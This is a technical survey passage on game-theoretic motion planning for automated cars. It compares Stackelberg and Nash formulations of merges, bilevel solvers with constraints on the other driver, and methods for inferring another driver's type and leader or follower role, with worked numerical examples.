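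Recordings lend some support to their doubt about leaders. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 12,000 interactions in six datasets. In merges, the two drivers changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 44% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset, and one clearly moved before the other in 34% to 48%. Neither a simultaneous game nor a leader-follower game fits every merge, and Li and colleagues caution that timing alone doesn't reveal what drivers know or intend.

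In the merge with continuous speeds, with rewards equal to minus the costs, the Nash equilibria are:

| Ego vehicle | Driver | Ego change a | Driver change h | Ego cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | Egoistic | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Egoistic | Prosocial | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Prosocial | Egoistic | 1.00 | −0.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

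The last row is the joint optimum, which an egoistic driver would have had reason to abandon. An egoistic ego vehicle does better facing a prosocial driver than a Stackelberg leader does facing an egoistic one, so estimating the driver's angle can be worth more than leading. A planner can also use this knowledge to exploit prosocial drivers. Two pure altruists would accept any pair of speed changes that differ by 2, so the model can't predict who will move. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) guards against such deadlocks with an instruction that the two angles should add to about 90 degrees. If both drivers are too accommodating, the AI driver goes first.

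To estimate a driver's angle, the planner predicts a trajectory for each candidate angle and gives more weight to the angles whose trajectories match the driver's actual motion. In a simulated merge, the estimate was poor until the cars began to affect each other, became accurate while they did, and then drifted away from the true value.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges. In the baseline, each car treated the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes, and the squared position error was scaled to 1. The game with egoistic drivers had an error of 0.947. Using the best fixed angle for each interaction lowered it to 0.821, and re-estimating the angle throughout the interaction lowered it to 0.753. The game with egoistic drivers therefore accounted for about a fifth of the 25% improvement, and letting preferences vary accounted for the rest.

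Part of that larger share may come from having an adjustable number. In the example they describe in detail, a driver in the main lane is egoistic two seconds in, prosocial at five seconds, when the car drops back, and egoistic again after the merge. A personality wouldn't change twice in a few seconds, so the angle seems to record whether the driver is yielding at the moment, which is useful for prediction but is weak evidence of character. Their finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers they merge in front of (p < 0.002) may not reflect character either, since a driver running out of lane has to push in whatever their temperament. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) adds that one angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little for anyone's safety including their own, from a selfish one. It also objects that drivers can't see where others want to go, so they can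 care only about things they can infer, such as the other driver's safety and comfort.

### Wrong information or wrong goals

These studies used simulated drivers and recordings, so nobody drove against the new planners. The studies also changed either the driver model or the objective, but none varied both in one experiment, and milder driving alone doesn't show which one had caused the aggression. In the merge, for example, iterated best response moves the ego vehicle from 0.4 to 2/3, and a courtesy weight of 0.5 also moves a Stackelberg leader to 2/3.

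The case of a driver who behaves just as the leader predicts separates the two explanations. The information assumption is then correct, yet the driver still does worse than in the Nash equilibrium (1.28 against 0.89, where lower is better). When a driver has to brake for a car cutting in, the problem is the leader's objective, and a better forecast would not fix it. The tailgating in Fisac and colleagues' simulation also suggests this, since it came from the planner with the more realistic information assumption.

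The ego vehicle's own cost function already penalises collisions heavily, so a crash usually means that the driver did something the planner hadn't predicted, or that the planner's search stopped at a bad plan. The courtesy term cannot correct a wrong prediction, because it uses the same predicted response. The driver holding 24 metres per second is the clearest example of a wrong prediction, but that driver ignored the ego vehicle altogether, and Fisac and colleagues don't report how their own planner would have performed in that case. A driver who reacts late would test their objection more directly.

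Courtesy does reduce both losses when the prediction fails. If the driver in the merge ignores the plan and holds their speed, the selfish leader's loss is 2.72 and the driver's is 2.56. With a courtesy weight of 0.5, the losses are 2.22 and 1.78, because the leader was relying less on the driver to make the gap.

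## Solving the problem when the driver has constraints: methods from 2019 to 2026

The gradient that Sadigh used to plan through a driver's response leaves out the limits that tyres, road edges and the other car place on the driver. This gradient is wrong once one of these limits takes effect, and no gradient exists at the exact point where the limit begins to take effect.

### A driver who can brake only so hard

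In the merge with continuous speeds, the costs were J_E = a² + (a − h − 2)² and J_H = h² + (a − h − 2)². Suppose the driver can now lose at most 0.7 metres per second in the time available, so h ≥ −0.7. Without the limit, the driver's best response was (a − 2)/2, which means braking by more than 0.7 whenever a is below 0.6. The best response therefore becomes:

h*(a) = −0.7 if a ≤ 0.6

h*(a) = (a − 2)/2 if a ≥ 0.6

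The graph of this response is flat up to a kink at a = 0.6, then rises with a slope of 0.5.

The leader's old plan, a = 0.4, relied on the driver braking by 0.8. The driver can now brake by only 0.7, which raises the plan's cost from 0.80 to 0.97. To the left of the kink at a = 0.6, the leader's cost is a² + (a − 1.3)², which is still falling at a slope of −0.2 when a reaches 0.6. To the right, the cost is a² + (a/2 − 1)², which rises from the kink at an initial slope of 0.5. Moving a in either direction from 0.6 raises the cost, so 0.6 is the best plan, at a cost of 0.85.

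The slope jumps from −0.2 to 0.5 and is never zero, so a search that stops only at a zero gradient may step back and forth across the kink. A planner that keeps using the unconstrained response slope of 0.5 stops in the wrong place. Even if it correctly predicts that the driver will brake by 0.7, it computes a gradient of 3a − 1.3 to the left of the kink and settles at a = 0.43, where its objective value is 0.94.

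The optimum is at the kink for any braking limit between 2/3 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the driver can brake as hard as the leader's plan requires, so the limit has no effect. Below 2/3, the driver is already braking as hard as possible at the leader's best plan, so the influence term is zero and the leader does no better than in the Nash equilibrium. A limit of 0.7 cuts the leader's advantage over the Nash outcome from 0.09 to 0.04. It also lowers the driver's cost from 1.28 to 0.98, because the leader can't rely on as much braking.

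Collision avoidance has a further complication, because the permitted responses depend on the leader's plan. Suppose merging also requires a − h to be at least 1.5. The answer depends on which player has to ensure this:

| Who must keep the gap | Ego change a | Driver change h | Ego cost | Driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| The driver | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
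| The ego vehicle | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

If the driver has the duty, the leader can't choose a below 0.8, because the driver would have no permitted response. Between 0.8 and 1, the driver keeps the gap at exactly 1.5, so h rises by one unit for each unit of a. The response slope can therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on which limit is in force. Cinar and Laine give the duty to whichever racing car is behind, and to both cars when they are side by side.

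*Open-Loop Stackelberg LQ Difference Games with Coupled-Affine Inequality Constraints* (September 2026) treats the general case of two-way dependence, in which the leader's announced plan changes what the follower can do and the follower's response can violate the leader's constraints. A plan is admissible only if it leaves the follower a feasible response and the follower's actual response satisfies the leader's constraints.

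### Writing two levels as one

Planners that handle these limits often start by replacing the driver's optimisation with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions. These are equations and inequalities that an optimum of a constrained problem must satisfy under mild assumptions. Write the driver's constraints as g(a, h) ≥ 0, so that g = h + 0.7 in the merge, and give each constraint a multiplier λ. The multiplier measures how quickly the driver's cost would fall if the limit became slightly looser. The driver's conditions are then:

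2h − 2(a − h − 2) − λ = 0

0 ≤ h + 0.7 ⊥ λ ≥ 0

The second line is a complementarity constraint. Both quantities must be at least zero, and ⊥ means that their product is zero. Either the driver could brake harder, so λ is zero and the limit has no effect, or the driver is at the limit and λ may be positive.

| Ego change a | Driver change h | Braking in reserve | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.4 |
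| 0.6 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

At the leader's optimum, a = 0.6, both quantities are zero. The driver brakes as hard as the limit allows but wouldn't brake harder if it were looser.

With these conditions in place of the driver's optimisation, the bilevel problem becomes a single-level one:

minimise J_E(a, h) over a, h and λ

subject to ∂J_H/∂h − λᵀ ∂g/∂h = 0 and 0 ≤ g(a, h) ⊥ λ ≥ 0,

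together with the ego vehicle's own limits. The solver no longer needs a formula for dh*/da. It moves a, h and λ together, and the constraints allow only combinations in which h meets the driver's conditions.

Schwarting and colleagues' KKT conditions gave a Nash equilibrium because each car's conditions treat the other cars' plans as fixed. In the single-level form, only the driver's conditions treat the leader's plan as fixed. The leader's choice of its plan a accounts for the resulting change in the driver's plan h, so the influence term remains. *Game Theory in Formula 1* (2025) makes the same substitution for racing cars. The leader's variables are constants in the derivation of the follower's conditions and become variables again in the combined problem.

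### Why the single-level problem is still hard

A complementarity constraint splits the permitted points into pieces. The merge has two pieces, one with λ = 0 and one with h = −0.7, and the leader's optimum is at the corner where they meet. Each further constraint can double the number of pieces. A driver with one braking limit at each of 30 time steps has up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of active and inactive limits.

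Clever algorithms can skip most of these combinations, but probably not in every case. Robert Jeroslow showed in 1985 that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. As with many scheduling and routing problems, nobody has a method for solving them that stays fast as the problem grows. Pierre Hansen, Brigitte Jaumard and Gilles Savard proved in 1992 that linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard, so they remain hard even if all the numbers in them are small.

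A small example shows how linear formulas can create this difficulty. The leader picks x between 0 and 1, and the follower maximizes y subject to y ≤ x and y ≤ 1 − x, so y is the smaller of x and 1 − x. If the leader needs y to be zero, it must choose x = 0 or x = 1, which is a yes-or-no decision. Many such decisions can encode the standard hard problems. The hardness proofs concern finding globally best solutions in the worst case. Planning for two cars over a few seconds may be much easier, but that isn't guaranteed in every situation.

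Even finding a locally best plan is difficult. Standard solvers approximate the constraints by straight lines near the current point. This is reliable only if the constraints satisfy a constraint qualification, which ensures that the lines describe the permitted region properly. One common version requires the gradients of all the constraints in force to be linearly independent. In the merge, this fails when the driver brakes at the limit and λ is positive, because the gradients of h + 0.7 and of the product λ(h + 0.7) point the same way. It also fails at the corner, where λ and h + 0.7 are both zero, because the gradient of the product is zero there. Another version requires a direction that leads into the interior of the region, but the region has no interior because λ and h + 0.7 can't both be positive.

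The usual remedy is to relax the product condition to λ(h + 0.7) ≤ ε for a small positive ε. This gives the feasible region some width, so standard solvers can work again, but it admits responses that are slightly worse than the driver's best. At a = 0.6, an ε of 0.01 allows a response in which the driver brakes by only 0.65 instead of 0.7. Reducing ε to 0.0001 cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005. The error shrinks only with the square root of ε, and a very small ε brings back the original numerical difficulties.

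The relaxation does no harm in this merge, because the driver brakes too little in every response it adds, which raises the leader's cost. The leader chooses 0.6 whatever the value of ε. A leader whose cost function rewarded gentle braking could use the slack to plan for a response that the driver wouldn't choose.

A penalty method instead removes the product condition and adds a multiple of λ(h + 0.7) to the leader's cost. If the multiple is too small, the solver may return a wrong prediction of the driver's reaction, because that prediction lowers the rest of the leader's cost by more than the penalty adds. If the multiple is too large, the cost changes so steeply near the corner that the search slows down.

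### When the conditions accept a bad response

The driver's problem in the merge is convex. Its cost curve is shaped like a single bowl and its permitted range has no gaps, so only the best response satisfies the KKT conditions. Steering around another car is not convex, because the driver can pass the car on either side but cannot go through it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is straddling two lanes, and let y be the driver's sideways position relative to it, with this cost:

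(y² − 1)² + 0.1(y + 1)

The derivative is zero at three points. The driver passes on the left near y = −1, at a cost of about 0; passes on the right near y = 1, at about 0.2; and heads straight for the ego vehicle near y = 0, at about 1.1. All three points satisfy the KKT conditions, but only the first is the best response.

The single-level problem therefore lets the leader choose whichever of the driver's stationary points is best for the leader. If the leader gains from the driver staying in the middle, it will predict that the driver does so. Checking the curvature of the driver's cost rules out the middle, which is a local maximum, but not passing on the right, which is better than all similar responses but worse than passing on the left. To be sure of finding the driver's best response, a planner has to solve the driver's problem globally or at least compare the alternatives.

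### Optimising a whole trajectory with the driver's conditions

*Interaction-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles using Bi-level Optimization* (Burger, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) applied the single-level form to full car trajectories. Its planner plans 6 seconds ahead in 30 steps. Both cars have limits on steering, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and the cars may not overlap. The planner is given the driver's cost function and assumes that the driver predicts the ego vehicle's trajectory correctly, as Sadigh's planner did.

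They make the driver's problem convex by approximating its constraints as linear and its cost as quadratic. They then relax the complementarity constraints as described above, which gives a local Stackelberg solution for the simplified driver. If the approximation starts with the driver on the left of the ego vehicle, the solver will probably miss a better solution with the driver on the right.

In simulated lane changes, the planner could slow the driver down or push the driver into another lane when its objective rewarded those effects, much like the 2016 planner. It also drove aggressively without those rewards. When the driver's desired speed was 15 metres per second and the ego vehicle's was 10, the ego vehicle changed lanes at once, forcing the driver to brake hard and stay behind.

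Burger and colleagues tried two ways to soften this. In the first, the ego vehicle minimised a weighted average of both cars' costs. With equal weights, it accelerated beyond its preferred speed so that the driver could brake less, and with a weight of 0.99 on the driver's cost, it became overly cautious. In the second, they added a constraint that the ego vehicle must not make the driver brake harder than 2 metres per second squared. The ego vehicle then sped up during the lane change, and the driver's braking stayed within the limit. Such a constraint takes one line in the single-level form, because the driver's acceleration is already a variable there.

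A limit on how much braking the leader may cause is different from a limit on how hard the driver can brake. If the driver in the small merge cannot brake by more than 0.5, the leader chooses a = 0.75, the driver brakes as hard as possible, and the driver's cost is 0.81. If the driver can brake harder but the leader must not cause more than 0.5 of braking, the leader must choose a = 1, and the driver's cost is 0.50. The driver brakes by 0.5 in both cases but gets a bigger gap in the second.

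A later version of this planner, written in Python, took an average of 97 milliseconds per plan with the shared cost and 84 milliseconds with the braking rule on a laptop processor. Both averages are short enough to replan within each 200-millisecond step, but using the planner in a car also requires knowing how long the slowest plan will take.

### Checking the pieces one at a time

Cinar and Laine keep the complementarity constraints exact and work through the pieces they create. Their method repeats four steps:

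1. Fix the leader's plan and solve the follower's problem, which gives a response and its multipliers.
2. List every piece that contains this point.
3. On each of these pieces, where the constraints are ordinary ones, check whether the leader could lower its cost.
4. If it could, move to the better point and start again. If no piece offers an improvement, stop.

In the merge, a search that starts at a = 0.5 finds the driver braking at the limit with λ = 0.2. Only one piece contains that point, and the leader's best plan on it is a = 0.6. The two pieces meet there, so the method checks both. The cost falls as a increases to 0.6 on the first piece and rises beyond 0.6 on the second. Neither piece has a better plan, so the search stops at the right answer without needing a zero gradient at the kink.

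Cinar and Laine prove that a point is a local optimum of the combined problem exactly when it is a local optimum on every piece that contains it. The method also solves the follower's own problem in the first step, so it avoids accepting a response that merely satisfies the KKT conditions, at least if that solution is a local minimum. The follower may still have a better response elsewhere.

In their racing game, each car plans ten steps of 0.1 seconds and the follower has 80 inequality constraints, so there could be 2⁸⁰ pieces. The method needs to check only the pieces that touch the current point. Their number doubles with each constraint whose slack and multiplier are both zero, as at the kink, so three such constraints would give eight pieces and twenty would give about a million.

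The proof certifies a solution but doesn't ensure that the search will find one. Cinar and Laine report that the solver depends heavily on its starting point and can settle on a poor local solution or fail. They first start it from the Nash equilibrium. If that fails, they start it from the plan the car would make on its own, and if that fails too, the car takes one step without any control input and tries again. Starting from the Nash equilibrium probably favours leader plans that resemble it. Cinar and Laine give no computing times, although they ran the method in thousands of simulated races.

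### Allowing the driver to respond at every step

The two methods above compute open-loop plans. *The computation of approximate feedback Stackelberg equilibria* (Li, Sojoudi and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a method for computing a feedback solution, in which the follower responds to the leader's action at each step.

They argue that replanning an open-loop solution at every step is no substitute for a feedback solution. In a small two-player example, the feedback leader moves first towards the target and the follower comes after it, while a leader that replans an open-loop solution waits in place for the follower to approach. The leaders behave differently even though nothing disturbs either player's motion.

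To find the feedback solution, Li and colleagues write KKT conditions for every player at every step and work backwards from the last step. The leader's conditions contain the slope of the follower's response, which is again undefined at the kink. Li and colleagues smooth the kink by requiring the product of each slack and its multiplier to equal a small positive number ρ instead of zero, and then reduce ρ in stages. This is called an interior-point method because it keeps the slacks and multipliers positive throughout.

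In the merge, smoothing replaces the sudden change in the driver's response slope, from 0 to 0.5, with a gradual one that passes through 0.25 at the kink. The leader's cost then has a minimum where its slope is zero. This minimum is at about a = 0.585 when ρ is 0.01 and 0.593 when ρ is 0.0001, and approaches 0.6 as ρ goes to zero.

An exact calculation would also need second and higher derivatives of the responses, because each earlier player and step differentiates the later responses again. Li and colleagues leave these derivatives out. For games with linear motion and quadratic costs, they prove that the missing derivatives vanish as ρ shrinks, but only where the true response is differentiable. At the kink in the merge, the second derivative grows from 1.25 at ρ = 0.01 to 12.5 at ρ = 0.0001, so the theorem doesn't cover a leader whose best plan lies exactly at the kink. For nonlinear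 games, they acknowledge that the approximation could in principle lead to a different equilibrium.

When its conditions hold, the method converges to a local solution, and the error eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each iteration. Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated merge of two lanes into one, with 20 steps and ten slightly different starting states. The first guess took the leader over the edge of the road. In the example they show, the trajectory was within its limits by the sixth iteration. They report progress by iteration rather than in seconds.

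The follower's cost in this merge depends only on its own heading, steering and acceleration. The follower reacts to the leader only because the constraints require the cars to keep a minimum distance and finish at the same speed. The unconstrained formula from 2016 would give a response slope of zero here, and so predict that the follower ignores the leader.

### A faster solver without limits on the follower

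*A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm*, from October 2026, uses sliding-mode control, a technique from control engineering that pushes a system onto a chosen surface and holds it there. Here, the surface is the set of points where the follower's derivative and the leader's total derivative are both zero. The method also uses the curvature of both cost functions to move towards local equilibria and away from other stationary points. In the steering example, it would avoid the solution where the driver heads straight for the ego vehicle, but not the one where the driver passes on the worse side.

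The method succeeded in all 500 non-convex test games, with a median of 26 iterations. The closest competitors that also always succeeded needed 456. But the method requires the derivative of the follower's cost to be zero at the best response, which isn't true for a driver braking at the limit. In the merge with a = 0.5, that derivative is 0.2. Handling road edges and braking limits would require steep penalties or some extension of the method, which might well change the iteration count.

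### Planning without a model of the follower

All these solvers need the follower's cost function. Li and Han (2023), in *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower*, assume only that the follower's response is always within a distance ε of the best one. The leader tries its current plan and several nearby plans, observes the responses, and estimates from the differences how the response changes with the plan. It then uses this estimate to take a gradient descent step on its own cost.

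In the merge without limits, a leader at a = 1 might try 0.9 and 1.1. A perfect driver would respond with −0.55 and −0.45, which gives the correct slope of 0.5. If each response can be off by 0.05, the estimated slope can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Trying plans further apart reduces this error, but the leader then measures an average slope over a range where the true slope may change. Both errors appear in Li and Han's bound.

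They prove that the method converges quickly to a neighbourhood of the leader's optimum, whose size depends on ε. The proof assumes that the response has no kinks and that the leader's cost, once it includes the response, is shaped like a single bowl. The limited driver violates the first assumption, but this has little effect here. If the leader tests plans 0.1 to either side and the driver responds perfectly, the method settles at about a = 0.58, where the leader's cost is 0.855 instead of 0.85.

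The greater obstacle on a road is the number of trials the algorithm needs. For a plan with ten numbers, the set of test directions that Li and Han work out in detail requires 21 driver responses per gradient step, but a car gets only one attempt at a merge. Li and Han tested the algorithm on quadratic cost functions, where trials are easy to repeat. It might suit a fleet that adjusts its merging policy over many encounters, if different drivers respond similarly.

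### Learned responses

A car can also learn beforehand how drivers respond, using recorded traffic. *Deep Interactive Motion Prediction and Planning* (2022) trained a driving policy on two large datasets, Lyft Level 5 and the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The policy predicts how each car reacts to the others as the scene unfolds, and a game-theoretic planner uses it to predict and plan at the same time. The learned model needs no hand-written cost function for the driver. Its predictions are least certain when the ego vehicle does something the recorded cars rarely did.

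*Driving is a Game*, from December 2025, starts from a learned predictor that ignores interaction. The predictor, LAformer, lists several possible trajectories for each surrounding car with a probability for each, and a rule-based generator lists candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. The planner never changes these trajectories. It repeatedly changes their weights, with every car in turn favouring those that do best against the others' current weights:

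new weight = old weight × exp(c × R)

Here R is a reward for avoiding the other cars, making progress and driving comfortably, and c is the planner's confidence that the other driver is adapting.

Suppose the predictor gives a driver an 80% chance of holding speed and a 20% chance of braking. The ego vehicle intends to merge, which makes the driver's reward for holding speed 2 points lower than for braking. With c = 1, one update raises the probability of braking to 65%. With c = 0.2, it rises only to 27%. The planner sets c by comparing the driver's observed motion with the adapted and original forecasts. If the original fits better, c falls and the planner moves back towards predict-then-plan, which is a sensible safeguard against drivers who don't react.

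In simulated lane changes from the interPlan benchmark, the planner scored 11% better than the best existing planners. It approximates a Nash equilibrium, though, because each car updates its weights with the others' weights fixed. The planner never computes how a driver's response would differ if the ego vehicle chose another plan, so it has no influence term. It also can't predict a response that is missing from the original list, such as braking when every listed trajectory has the driver holding speed.

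### What a Nash equilibrium saves in computation

Some planners accept a Nash equilibrium because it can turn the two levels into one ordinary minimisation. Evens, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2021), in *Learning MPC for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, model traffic as a potential game, in which a single function captures what every player gains or loses by changing its own plan. The merge happens to be one. Its function is:

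P = a² + h² + (a − h − 2)²

P has the same derivative as J_E with respect to a, and the same derivative as J_H with respect to h. Minimising P gives a = 2/3 and h = −2/3, which is the Nash equilibrium. The driver's limit of −0.7 does not affect this result, and the calculation needs no complementarity constraint or response slope. The ego vehicle's objective J_E is 0.89 at this equilibrium, compared with 0.85 when it leads.

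In their highway merges, Evens and colleagues let all the cars share the collision constraints and enforce them with a quadratic penalty. The planner also learns other drivers' preferences and limits from their behaviour as it drives. The shared cost function is a strong assumption, since real drivers' interests may not fit a single function. *Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (2025) finds a Nash equilibrium by search, fast enough to make testing on an electric shuttle bus practical.

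| Method | Solution | What it assumes about the follower | Guarantee | Test | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues | Stackelberg, open-loop | Known cost and limits | Local, for a simplified follower | Simulated lane changes | 84 to 97 ms per plan in a later version |
| Cinar and Laine | Stackelberg, open-loop | Known cost and limits | Certifies a local solution if it finds one | Simulated two-car races | No times given |
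| Li and colleagues | Stackelberg, feedback | Known cost and limits | Local and approximate, under conditions | Simulated merge | Iterations only |
| *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm* | Stackelberg | Known smooth cost, no limits | Local | 500 test games | Median of 26 iterations |
| Li and Han | Stackelberg | Near-best, smooth responses | Ends near the optimum, under conditions | Quadratic test problems | 21 responses per step for ten numbers |
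| Evens and colleagues | Nash | Shared cost, partly learned | Equilibrium at a minimum of the shared function | Simulated highway merges | Solved while driving |
| *Driving is a Game* | Approximate Nash | Learned list of trajectories | Depends on the list and the reward | Simulated urban driving | Fixed number of rounds |

The computing figures are hard to compare because an iteration may involve a little algebra or a complete optimisation, and the test problems range from a few numbers to full trajectories. In their 2025 survey, Lin and Tian still describe solving the two-level problem in real time as a challenge. Kataria and colleagues avoid it by enumerating a short list of accelerations, which takes less than a millisecond but gives up continuous trajectories.

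A practical planner could combine the two approaches by enumerating the options of merging ahead of the driver or behind, then using a local solver to refine the trajectory for each. This would address the local solvers' dependence on their starting point, and several solver runs, each taking under 100 milliseconds, could run in parallel. However, the driver may also have several distinct responses to each option, and the planner would have to compare those before relying on one.

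## Deciding who leads: uncertain drivers, uncertain roles and simultaneous play

Most Stackelberg solvers take the driver's cost function as given, and all of them assume that the driver will act as the follower. An automated car that meets an unfamiliar driver on a slip road can rely on neither assumption. It has observed only a few seconds of the driver's motion, and part of that motion is a reaction to the car's own actions.

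### What kind of driver it is

Suppose that in the merge with continuous speeds, the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. An attentive driver responds with h = (a − 2)/2, as before, and a distracted driver holds speed whatever the ego vehicle does. The ego vehicle's best plan is a = 0.4 with an attentive driver and a = 1 with a distracted one. If it can't tell which type of driver it faces, its best plan is a = 0.77, at an average cost of 1.54. Knowing the type beforehand would lower the average cost to 1.40. That reduction of 0.14 is larger than the 0.09 the ego vehicle gained by leading, compared with the Nash outcome, when the driver's costs were known.

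*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) makes a similar comparison for lane changes on a simulated freeway. One planner knew every driver's hidden characteristics, and another assumed that all drivers were alike. The first did significantly better, and this difference is the most that any method of estimating drivers' characteristics could gain in this simulation.

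A planner can estimate a driver's type by watching, but different types may behave alike until something calls for a reaction. Sadigh and three co-authors therefore had the car provoke one, in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016). The car keeps a belief b(θ), the probability that the driver is of type θ, where each type has its own cost function. After choosing a and seeing the driver do h, it updates the belief:

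b_new(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(h | a, θ)

P is the noisily rational driver's probability of choosing h, computed with that type's costs. The planner measures its remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the belief:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

With two types, the entropy is 1 when they are equally likely, 0.47 when the odds are nine to one, and 0 when the car is certain. The planner then minimises:

J_E − λ[H(b) − H(b_new)],

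averaged over the possible types. The weight λ sets how much the car will give up for information. Because the planner can predict how each type would respond to a candidate plan, it can also predict how much it would learn, and it favours plans that make the types act differently.

In the merge, suppose an attentive driver's cost is h² + (a − h − 2)² and a distracted driver's is only h². The ego vehicle initially considers both types equally likely, and the driver responds as an attentive driver most likely would. If the ego vehicle chooses a = 1, the driver brakes by 0.5 and the belief that the driver is attentive rises to 64%. If it holds its speed (a = 0), the driver brakes by 1 and the belief rises to 79%. Holding speed is the better test because it makes an attentive driver likely to brake harder, which a distracted driver is less likely to do.

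Sadigh made the two types by adjusting a learned cost function, with a high weight on collisions for attentive drivers and a lower one for distracted drivers. The planner came up with a different test in each of three scenarios:

| Test | Attentive people | The car's next move with distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging into the driver's lane | Kept a larger distance | Returned to its own lane |
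| Braking in front of the driver | Kept a larger distance | Braked less |
| Inching into a junction | Slowed and did not cross | Stopped, and even backed up |

Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in the simulator, both while paying attention to the road and while playing a game on a phone. They encountered a car that probed them and a car that only watched. Across both cars, the average belief in "attentive" was 0.66 when people were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. The probing car's belief was closer to the truth in both cases (p < 0.0001).

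Probing helped, but averages of 0.66 and 0.34 are still far from certainty. In the two-choice merge, going first is the better choice only if the driver fails to yield less than one time in six, and the threshold is far lower if a crash carries a realistic penalty. The averages do include the early moments, when the car had little evidence. The study also favored the method, because participants were told to act as one of the model's two types, and a partly distracted driver might fit neither.

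Testing a driver this way is risky because the driver whom the car most needs to identify is also the least able to cope if the test goes wrong. Sadigh found the car's usual reward function inadequate for the experiments because in some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle, collided with it or left the road. The entropy term also rewards information that has no bearing on the decision. Even if merging behind is plainly best with either type of driver, the car still has a reason to probe. Sadigh chose λ by experiment and did not claim to have found the best balance between learning and driving.

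A car can also test a driver's intentions without provoking them. When the car had to work out whether a simulated driver alongside wanted to merge into its lane, it slowed down and moved aside. A driver who wanted to merge then began to do so, and finished sooner than with a car that only observed, although the car's reward function did not reward helping.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, show that a planner can misjudge a driver if it only watches. In their simulation, a driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second was following an automated car doing 20. After 50 seconds, a planner that only watched estimated the driver's desired speed at 19.86, because a driver stuck behind a slow car looks like one who is content with its speed. A planner that alternated five seconds of watching with five of probing, choosing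 the actions that would shift its current belief the most, estimated 23.56. Most merges take much less than 50 seconds, so this method suits a car that stays near the same driver for a while. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) applies probing to groups, and *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023) applies it to noisy followers in trajectory games.

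For mandatory lane changes, Zhang and co-authors designed a Stackelberg controller in 2019 that estimates the other driver's aggressiveness during the drive. Suppose the driver in the merge example has the cost wh² + (a − h − 2)², where a higher w means the driver is less willing to change speed. The driver's best response is then (a − 2)/(1 + w). If the ego vehicle chooses 0.4 and the driver brakes by 0.4 instead of the expected 0.8, then w is 3, and the ego vehicle's best plan rises from 0.4 to 0.72. This inference assumes the driver is following, but an ordinary driver who was trying to lead would also have braked by 0.4.

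### Whether the driver is following at all

Some planners use a rule to decide who leads. *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2022) makes the vehicle that would reach the conflict point first the leader. *Game-theoretic Energy Management Strategies With Interacting Agents in Formula 1* (2024) treats the car behind as the leader, because it attacks and the car ahead has to defend. In a model of cars and pedestrians, *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users* (2021) got the best results with the car, the faster of the two, as leader.

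Each rule is sensible in the setting it was devised for, but different rules can give different leaders in the same situation. If the ego vehicle is slightly ahead of a faster driver in the main lane, the driver leads under the Formula 1 rule, while either could lead under the junction rule, depending on who would arrive first. Two automated cars using different rules could therefore each assign itself the role of leader.

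In *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) treat the role as hidden, so the car has to infer it. In their model, a leader is a driver who intends to proceed and a follower is one who intends to yield. The follower prepares for the worst without seeing the leader's plan, which it would see in a true Stackelberg game. In the two-choice merge, a driver who goes might crash and get −10, while a driver who yields gets −1 at worst, so a follower yields. A leader expects this and goes. Liu and colleagues chose this cautious follower because some assumptions of the Stackelberg model generally don't hold between drivers.

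The leader in the game does not always end up in front on the road. As the slip road runs out, the penalty for leaving the road makes the car on it merge, even if every driver in the main lane is a leader. Those drivers foresee the merge and slow down for their own safety.

The ego vehicle starts by assuming that each driver is equally likely to be a leader or a follower. At every step, it compares the driver's motion with the prediction for each role and raises the probability of the role that fits better. Suppose the follower model predicts a speed of 19 metres per second and the leader model predicts 20, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 for prediction error. If the ego vehicle measures 19.2, the probability that the driver is a follower rises from 50% to 77%. A second reading like this raises it to 92%.

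The planner then compares 162 trajectories for the ego vehicle, including some that abandon the lane change halfway. Among those with less than a 10% probability of an unsafe state, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Because the model predicts a single trajectory for each role, that probability is the total belief in the roles that would make the plan unsafe. A plan that would hit a leader, who proceeds, therefore becomes acceptable after the second reading, when the probability that the other driver is a leader has fallen to 8%. The 10% limit is looser than the one in 500 worked out earlier for a crash payoff of −1,000, but the risk is lower than the limit suggests because the planner can still abort the lane change later.

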